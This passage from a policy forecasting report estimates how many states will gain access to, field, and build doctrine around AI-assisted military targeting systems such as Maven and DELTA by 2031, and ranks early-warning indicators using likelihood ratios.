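The American partners are five Asia-Pacific states (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and Singapore) and the six Gulf monarchies. They have the money and, in several cases, a dangerous neighbour. On capacity alone they should adopt as fast as western Europe. The estimate is lower because none of them has a contract for a targeting platform on record. A wider search would be more likely to raise the count for this group than for any other.

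Likely customers for Chinese targeting software include Pakistan, Egypt and Serbia, which have all bought Chinese armed drones. They score zero because there is no product for them to buy. If a Chinese firm signed its first contract with a foreign army in 2028, the army would need until about 2030 to field the system, and the buyer's government might never announce it.

Turkey has more potential buyers. Of the 24 states whose first armed drones came from Turkey since 2021, 19 are outside both NATO and the Gulf. Azerbaijan, which bought from Turkey and Israel, is an obvious candidate. Armies in this group could use the software in combat long before their own headquarters depend on it, by borrowing a supplier's engineers for a war. But many of the 19, such as Chad, Mali and Togo, are in the low-capacity row and strike too few targets to need a system that ranks hundreds.

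Russia and China may well have fielded targeting systems already, but the estimate adds only one new state from the five that build their own, because it requires public evidence.

### What forecasters have been asked

Public forecasting sites offer little to compare with these numbers. The closest question, on a copy of a prediction-market page titled *By the end of 2025, will a NATO country announce that it…*, is about the use of AI in military defence decisions. Its rules exclude AI in weapons, the use of combat robots and ground tactics, but leave unclear whether a ranked target list is a "defence decision" or part of tactics. Even complete knowledge of Maven would not settle how the question should resolve, so its odds would be weak evidence about adoption.

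The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024) concerns a much more distant event. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental work. Metaculus pools predictions from volunteers, and the 59 who forecast on this question put the chance at 6 percent in late 2025. Their forecast is relevant to whether companies will replace states as military powers, but not to which states will buy from companies.

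The same site supplied expert forecasters for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), a project on how likely various measures were to build confidence between nuclear rivals, beginning with the United States and China. The project shows that a policy institute can commission forecasts on narrow security questions. A useful question here would specify a threshold, a date and a standard of proof, such as whether, by the end of 2028, official documents will identify headquarters in at least seven states as using an AI decision-support system for targeting outside trials. Based on the estimates above, the chance that seven states will have such headquarters by then is about even, and somewhat lower if only official documents count as proof.

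### What would break the forecast

The access forecast would be furthest off if a cheap exporter of targeting software emerged. New owners of armed drones rose from about two a year to nearly eight after Turkey's exports grew. If a comparable seller of targeting software added six states a year from 2029, 18 more would have access by the end of 2031, bringing the total to 38, above the top of the range. The number of states fielding the software would change much less, because only the six buyers of 2029 would have had two years to install the system and learn it. That would bring the fielding total to 19, still just inside the range. The ranges therefore assume that no such seller has more than a handful of foreign customers before 2030.

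An update that added target ranking to Turkish drones could make the access figures outdated even faster. According to Drone Wars UK, eight states that already had armed drones have imported Turkish ones since 2021, in addition to the 24 first-time owners. Up to 32 states could therefore have access within months.

A war between major powers would have its greatest effect on doctrine. The forecast of three states assumes that armies will delegate strike approval as slowly as they do in peacetime. If NATO's European members were fighting Russia in 2029, most of the armies with systems in trials would probably rush them into use and let junior commanders approve strikes. The doctrine count could pass seven, the top of its range, within a year. A war elsewhere would have a weaker effect. The Iran campaign has increased interest in the software, but foreign ministries have mostly responded with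 evaluations and letters of intent.

The forecast could also be too high. Denmark's decision shows that a political quarrel can end a purchase at a late stage. If Washington cut off an ally's Maven licence, governments across Europe would have to wait for products that are still in trials, and fielding in 2031 could fall to the bottom of the forecast range.

The count could be wrong even if adoption goes as expected. Jones (2026), in *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool*, reports that Poland's version of Maven will be called Saturn, so a researcher who searched only for the American name could miss it. Broad trackers have the opposite problem of counting too much. The *Global Military AI Tracker* lists 73 countries, excluding the United States and China, and found military AI activity in all of them. Since it includes drone projects and contracts with AI firms of many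 kinds, a forecaster who used it as a baseline would conclude that the spread of military AI was nearly complete.

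## Early-warning indicators

Since the *Global Military AI Tracker* found military AI activity everywhere it looked, learning that a country has some should not change anyone's forecast. An early-warning indicator has to do better. It is a sign that outsiders can see, that appears before adoption, and that is more common among states that go on to adopt than among states that don't. (Adoption here means fielding, unless the text names another mark.)

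Forecasters measure how well a sign separates future adopters from other states with a likelihood ratio, which is the share of future adopters that show the sign divided by the share of other states that show it. If 60 percent of future adopters run a trial of AI-assisted targeting and only 10 percent of other states do, a trial has a ratio of six. A sign that every state shows has a ratio of one and doesn't help identify future adopters.

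Early signs tend to be weak evidence that a military will adopt the doctrine, because announcing an ambition takes a ministry almost no effort. Later signs usually distinguish adopters from non-adopters better but leave little time to react.

| Stage | Sign | Where it becomes public | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Goal for targets per day | Officers' press briefings | A plea for money with no purchase behind it |
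| Early | New data or targeting unit | Service announcements, defence press | A renamed unit, or one that follows adoption |
| Early | Visit to a wartime user | Ministers' press conferences | A show of solidarity |
| Middle | Tender or budget line | Procurement portals, spending plans | Money for general networks |
| Middle | Export approval | Notices from the seller's government | A sale that stalls |
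| Middle | Operators training abroad | Posts by the supplier or the buyer's forces | Training for an alliance post |
| Middle | Alliance exercise | News pages of NATO and host armies | A test of data formats |
| Late | Revised targeting manual | Published doctrine, freedom-of-information releases | A routine new edition that mentions AI |
| Late | Junior commanders approving strikes | Parliamentary answers, inquiries, leaks | Looser rules for one campaign, without software |
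| Late | Cuts to civilian-harm staff | Budgets, press reports | A political cut unrelated to software |

### Signs before a purchase

Goals for the number of targets are the weakest of the early signs. During the exercise Dynamic Front 26 in February 2026, Brigadier General Steven Carpenter, who leads the US Army's multidomain command in Europe, set a goal of at least 1,500 targets in 24 hours. According to Army Times, he wanted to find, track and pass on that many, whereas Defense One's *US-NATO exercise rehearses taking out 1,500 targets a day* (2026) describes a goal of firing on them. Passing on 1,500 targets requires better software, but hitting them also requires a great many shells and missiles, so an army with that goal might spend its money on munitions. Carpenter was also speaking for an army that already had Maven, so his goal doesn't indicate which of the allies at the exercise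 will buy a system.

The Week's *Indian Army declares 2026 the 'Year of Networking & Data Centricity'* (2026) explains the phrase as sharing data across the forces so that the best-placed weapon can engage a target at once. An army could do that without AI, using good radios and a database. The Indian newspaper The Tribune later reported on newly raised "Divyaastra" batteries, which combine long-range guns and surveillance drones with AI-enabled fusion centres, and on AI systems that can recommend targeting solutions. This is stronger evidence because it describes decision support, but it rests on the army's account of its own units. If the army named the product and an outsider confirmed that gunners use it, India's open entries for access and fielding would both change to yes.

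A new unit can also appear too late to serve as an early warning. Egozi's *New AI Division In IDF* reports that Israel created an AI division inside its military's communications and cyber directorate, mainly to bring existing projects together. Israeli forces had already used AI targeting software in war by then.

Ministerial visits are useful early warnings when the visitor names a system and a date. On 11 May 2026 the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said in Kyiv that Germany would work "very intensively" with DELTA in the second half of the year and might adopt such a system (Litnarovych, 2026, *Berlin Eyes Ukraine’s DELTA Battlefield Network While Bundeswehr Studies Ukrainian Combat Tactics*). Germany's letter of intent followed about six months later. Dozens of ministers have visited Kyiv since 2022 without being so specific.

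The same report contains a false alarm. It describes a new memorandum that gives Ukraine's partners access to combat data from DELTA, but according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, Germany's letter of intent gives Germany no such access. The memorandum may cover separate projects. Anyone who read it as the start of a full transfer would have overestimated what Germany was getting.

### Signs around a purchase

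Neither of Maven's known foreign sales began with an open competition, so watching for tenders would have given no warning of them. NATO bought from Palantir alone. Rzeczpospolita reports that Polish staffs analysed Palantir's products, decided that they met the army's needs, and then negotiated a contract. The best public warning of the Polish sale was the letter of intent that the government and Palantir signed 13 months earlier. The letter was a vague signal, since PAP's *Poland's defence ministry signs letter of intent with American Palantir Technologies INC* describes its subjects as AI, information technology and cybersecurity.

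Opposition was a late sign that the Polish deal was close. In October 2026 a radio station reported that the army's cyber command and Palantir had signed a confidentiality agreement. In early November, activists and some politicians marched to the presidential palace to demand an independent audit and a parliamentary debate, and the ministry signed the contract later that month. A protest often means that a purchase is near, though politics can still stop one, as Denmark's abandoned deal shows.

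Budget lines are often too broad to show how much a military is spending on targeting. Britain plans to spend £740 million on connecting sensors, commanders and weapons, according to Janes, but that sum also covers a secret cloud and navigation and timing services. The share that will reach targeting staff is unknown.

An export approval shows that a buyer asked for a system and removes one obstacle to getting it, but it is a poor guide to when the buyer will field it, as American drone sales show. Washington approved the sale of armed Reapers to the United Arab Emirates in July 2020, the next administration paused the sale, and the Emirates was still asking for the aircraft in late 2026. Italy received approval to arm its Reapers in 2015 and had armed ones in operation about eight years later. Taiwan received approval in 2020, and its first two drones arrived in the middle of 2026, apparently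 unarmed.

Operator training has been a much more reliable indicator, because governments rarely train crews for equipment they don't expect to own. Malaysian crews qualified on Turkish drones in November 2025, and their first aircraft arrived five months later. In July 2022 Azerbaijan announced that some of its personnel had qualified as pilots of the Akinci, a large Turkish drone, and in February 2024 a video confirmed the purchase.

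When a training course covers targeting software, a forecaster has to check whose system the students will use. According to NATO's Joint Warfare Centre (*The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System*, 2025), more than 100 people took Maven courses in Norway in August 2025, one for users and one for developers. They trained on the alliance's copy, which NATO had bought five months earlier. The courses were a sign that NATO was fielding Maven, but did not indicate that any member would buy its own.

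Testing a system at a multinational exercise is an early but unreliable sign that foreign militaries will adopt it. Ukrainian officials tested whether DELTA, a battlefield awareness system, could exchange data with allied systems at a NATO exercise in 2024, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024). Ukrinform's *NATO member mulling export of Ukraine’s DELTA battlefield awareness system* reports that in April 2025 a Ukrainian deputy minister mentioned an enquiry about DELTA from a NATO country she would not name. No ally expects access before 2027, so the exercise came about three years before the earliest expected access. Dozens of other systems go through such tests without finding a foreign buyer.

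### Signs after a purchase

A revised manual is the strongest evidence of doctrine when outsiders can read it. Britain publishes NATO's *AJP-3.9* in full, but Tollast and colleagues cite a copy of its own policy, JSP 900, that was released under a freedom-of-information request with passages blacked out. Governments are most likely to withhold the passages on who may approve what. The indicator in a new edition is a rule that officers could not follow without the software, since a mention of AI in the introduction is a false alarm.

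Outsiders usually don't learn that junior commanders can approve strikes until one goes wrong. Proposals to delegate that authority are much easier to find. The JAPCC article on NATO's targeting calls for commanders to delegate authority in advance, but its author is a retired British air vice-marshal who works for Oracle, which sells cloud computing and could gain from the change. The article is therefore advocacy, not evidence of what NATO will do. Authority can also move for reasons unrelated to software, as it did for American strikes in Somalia months before Maven's vision models arrived.

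Cuts to civilian-protection staff are a poor indicator that a military will adopt AI-assisted targeting. The Pentagon cut its civilian protection offices years after American troops began using Maven, and Tollast and colleagues connect the cuts to a political preference for "maximum lethality". Most states have never had such offices. When a state does close one, the closure is better evidence of how its military will use a targeting system than of whether it will acquire one.

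### Drone orders as a test

Past sales of armed drones show how much warning an order gives. Drone Wars UK dates eight Turkish sales precisely enough to measure the wait.

| Buyer | Order or contract | First delivery reported | Wait in months | Reported strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | June 2020 | By autumn 2020 | 3–5 | Yes |
| Niger | November 2021 | May 2022 | 6 | Yes |
| Croatia | November 2024 | November 2025 | 12 | None |
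| Romania | April 2023 | Mid-2024 | About 14 | None |
| Albania | December 2022 | March 2024 | 15 | None |
| Poland | June 2021 | October 2022 | 16 | None |
| Kuwait | June 2023 | July 2025 | 25 | None |
| Malaysia | May 2023 | April 2026 | 35 | None |

The typical wait was 14 or 15 months. The true figure is longer, because the table leaves out buyers who are still waiting, such as Angola, which signed in March 2023.

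The two buyers that went on to strike with their drones waited the least time for delivery, so orders gave the least warning in the cases that mattered most. Other armies at war gave no advance warning. For example, photographs and satellite images first confirmed that Ethiopia had armed drones when the aircraft were already in the country. Delivery did not always mean that a country was ready to use its drones. Niger was still training pilots and image analysts and building a base for the drones when they arrived.

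A drone purchase followed by a new base and trained crews is better evidence of fielding than a purchase alone. Turkmenistan and Kazakhstan, for example, may have bought drones for prestige and are not known to have used them. Drone Wars UK raises the possibility that Kyrgyzstan also bought its drones for prestige, but the country's president opened a base for them in September 2022, the day before fighting broke out on the border, which suggests that the army meant to use them.

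Some announced plans also failed. Serbia's president said in 2022 that the country would buy TB2 drones, but Serbia cancelled the deal after Turkey supplied the same model to Kosovo. India gave up on its own armed drone in January 2024 after more than a decade of work.

This test uses a list of states that have drones or are close to getting them, so it can show how long adopters waited but not how many other states gave the same signals and did not go on to acquire drones. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires data on both groups, and nobody has collected either for targeting software, so the ratios below are judgements.

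### Why software is harder to see

Researchers often learned of a state's drones from sources other than that state. Satellite images revealed Egypt's Chinese drones in 2016 and a Turkish drone at a Rwandan airport in 2024. Turkey's report to the UN arms register for 2021 listed three armed drones for Saudi Arabia that neither government had announced. The register covers major weapons such as tanks and aircraft but has no category for software. Pictures of an aircraft do not always show who owns it, since the Turkish drones seen at an Egyptian airbase in 2026 may belong to Sudan.

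Most of the visible evidence that a military uses a targeting platform is evidence it chooses to release, because software can't be spotted on a runway or recovered from a crash site. Palantir will have no remote access to Poland's copy, so even the vendor won't be able to monitor how much staff use it. Janes, for example, illustrated Rozouvan's article on NATO's Norfolk command with a photograph of Maven on a screen in Alaska, taken by the Alaska National Guard. In the same article, Vice Admiral James Morley, the command's deputy head, says of Maven that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". That remark, made a year after NATO signed its contract, is better evidence about fielding than most official announcements, but it was available only because Morley was candid with a reporter.

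Descriptions of the same product also vary. In Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026), the Polish ministry lists logistics, cyberdefence, training, reconnaissance and command as uses, but not targeting. Rzeczpospolita, drawing on a military publisher, reports that the army analysed its targeting needs before buying and that the software will help to designate targets. A researcher who relied on the ministry's list could leave Poland out of the count.

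Home-built systems leave even less evidence, because there is no contract or export licence to find. Ukraine started developing DELTA in 2015, and its forces received permission to use it in February 2023, according to h.ua. An outsider relying on that permission as a sign of adoption would have noticed the system a year into a full-scale war.

### Updating a forecast on one sign

Suppose a state has a 10 percent chance of fielding a targeting system by the end of 2031, and its defence ministry then signs a contract for a one-year trial. If such trials are six times as common among future adopters as among other states, the likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by 6 gives odds of 6 to 9, so the chance rises to 6 / (6 + 9), or 40 percent.

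Counting states gives the same answer. Of 100 such states, ten will adopt. Six of those ten sign trial contracts, as do nine of the other 90. So 15 states sign trial contracts, and six of them adopt.

An indicator's effect on a forecast depends on the starting estimate. The same trial would raise the estimate for a small NATO member from 6 to 28 percent, but for Britain only from 90 to 98 percent. It makes sense to spend most of the monitoring effort on states whose chances are low or middling.

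A state with no known trial is less likely to adopt. Four of the 85 such states go on to adopt, which lowers the estimate from 10 percent to about 5. For software, the estimate should fall by less, because some of the 85 will have run trials in secret.

Now suppose that, three months into the trial, the supplier announces that it has trained 40 of the state's officers. This should raise the forecast only slightly, because training is part of the trial. Most of the 15 states with trials will have it, including most of those that never adopt. If five of the six future adopters announce training, and six of the nine others do, the chance of adoption rises from 40 percent to 5 in 11, or 45 percent. Considered without the trial, training might also be six times as common among future adopters as among other states, but it would be a mistake to multiply the odds by six again, which would turn 6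 to 9 into 36 to 9, or 80 percent.

Analysts can judge how much a second sign adds by checking how often it appears among states that have already shown the first. A visit, a field test and a letter of intent, like Germany's, are steps in one process, but some states drop out at each step, so each one still adds a little evidence. Several reports of one event add none. For example, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) and Warsaw Business Journal covered the same Polish contract. Repetition can also make a state look like an adopter when it isn't one. The Greek site Onalert named Norway beside Germany in a headline about access to DELTA, although the Ukrainian ministry's announcement presented Germany alone as the first.

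### A ranked watch list

The ranking below is based on how much each sign would change the forecasts for the end of 2031 and how hard it would be to mistake for something else. The forecasts are that about 20 states will have access to a national system, 13 will field one and three will have changed their doctrine. The effects on the forecasts are estimates.

| Rank | Sign | Direction | Effect on the forecast |
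|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A foreign army buys a Chinese or Turkish targeting platform | Faster | Access rises to 25 or more; fielding by one at most |
| 2 | Washington suspends or refuses an ally's Maven licence | Slower | Fielding falls towards 8 |
| 3 | An update lets exported Turkish drones mark and rank targets | Faster | Access could pass 32 within months; fielding hardly moves |
| 4 | A published rule ties approval to the software's output | Faster | Doctrine rises to 4 or 5 |
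| 5 | A small NATO member names a headquarters that uses its own system outside trials | Faster | Fielding rises by two or three, since 24 others are in a similar position |
| 6 | Governments take approval back to the capital after a strike kills civilians | Slower | Doctrine falls to 1 or 2; access stays the same |
| 7 | Poland has named no headquarters using its system by the end of 2029 | Slower | Fielding falls by one or two |
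| 8 | A supplier trains operators for an army in the Gulf or Asia | Faster | Fielding rises by about one |
| 9 | Germany signs a binding DELTA agreement that includes AI functions | Faster | Germany's chance of fielding rises from 50 to about 65 percent |
| 10 | A state with no known system opens a tender | Faster | Access rises by less than one; fielding hardly at all if the tender comes after 2029 |

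The sixth sign would be easy to misread, because a government that tightens its approval rules may keep buying software. The seventh has a late date because the forecast already gives Poland a 60 percent chance of not having fielded its system by the end of 2028, so a lack of news until then would not be surprising. Another year without a named headquarters would lower Poland's chance for 2031 from 80 percent to a little under 60, and would suggest that other buyers will also need longer.

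Three events due by the end of December 2026 will probably attract more attention than they deserve. In one, NATO plans to pass targeting data between at least two member states in central and eastern Europe, the first test of its kind (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*). The result will show whether the network works, but countries can take part without owning any AI software. The most interesting detail would be which country's officer approved the target.

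The ten companies NATO chose to build additions to Maven will also demonstrate their work. NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, is paying each of them €100,000, enough for a prototype but far too little for a product a national army could depend on (NATO DIANA, 2026).

Britain has promised an "incremental uplift" to its Digital Targeting Web. Delivering it would add little to the total, since Britain already has a 90 percent chance of fielding by 2031. It would be more informative if Britain failed to deliver even this small improvement on time, because it has had official backing, money and trials since 2025, and most of the states behind it have less of all three.
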